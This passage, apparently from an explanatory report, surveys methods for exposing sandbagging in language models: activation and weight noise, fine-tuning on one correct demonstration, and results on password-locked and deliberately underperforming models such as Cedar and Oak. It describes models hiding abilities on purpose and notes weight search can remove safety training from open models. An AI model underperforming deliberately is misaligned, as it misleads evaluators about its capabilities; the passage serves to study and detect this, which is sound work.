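Fuzzing can also add noise to the activations. Small experiments with this in 2025 had mixed results. In one, Qwen2.5-7B had instructions to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes. Noise clearly helped it answer correctly when it had to respond immediately, but helped only moderately when it could reason first. In another, noise made the model more likely to admit that it had followed a hint in the prompt.

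A password-locked mathematics model was harder to unlock. On 32 problems, noise brought no improvement when the model always chose its most probable next token. When the model sampled its tokens, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little. Using noise to generate a wider range of answers and then training the model on the correct ones never really helped. In separate work on a locked DeepSeek model, a trained vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%. The direction of the change therefore seems to matter, as it did for the tractor controller.

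### Finding an ability without a correct example

In the auditing game, gradient training recovered far more hidden ability than noise did. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a single correct demonstration of each task, which raised Cedar's score on Intercode CTF from 31% to 59% and Oak's from 28% to 64%. This removed the sandbagging completely, but it was not a reliable test for sandbagging either, because one honest model also rose from 28% to 98% at tic-tac-toe.

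Testing with noise requires no demonstrations. The evaluator only has to score answers, which is often easier than producing them. If no human expert can solve a task but a program can check the solution, noise can still be used. Reinforcement learning can be used too, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model consistently avoids good answers.

The reason for a low score matters less if the evaluator only wants to know what a model can do. If a noisy copy repeatedly solves new problems, then a small change to the original weights is enough to bring out the ability, whether the model was hiding it or had simply never received a suitable prompt. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the noise may have damaged the ability along with whatever was suppressing it. Tice and colleagues recommend the method as one of several defences, and in that role it is better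 suited to drawing out abilities than to detecting intent.

The evaluator also needs write access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes when comparing detection methods. Developers have this access and can grant it to regulators, but anyone can change the weights of an open model and can also use weight search to remove its safety training.
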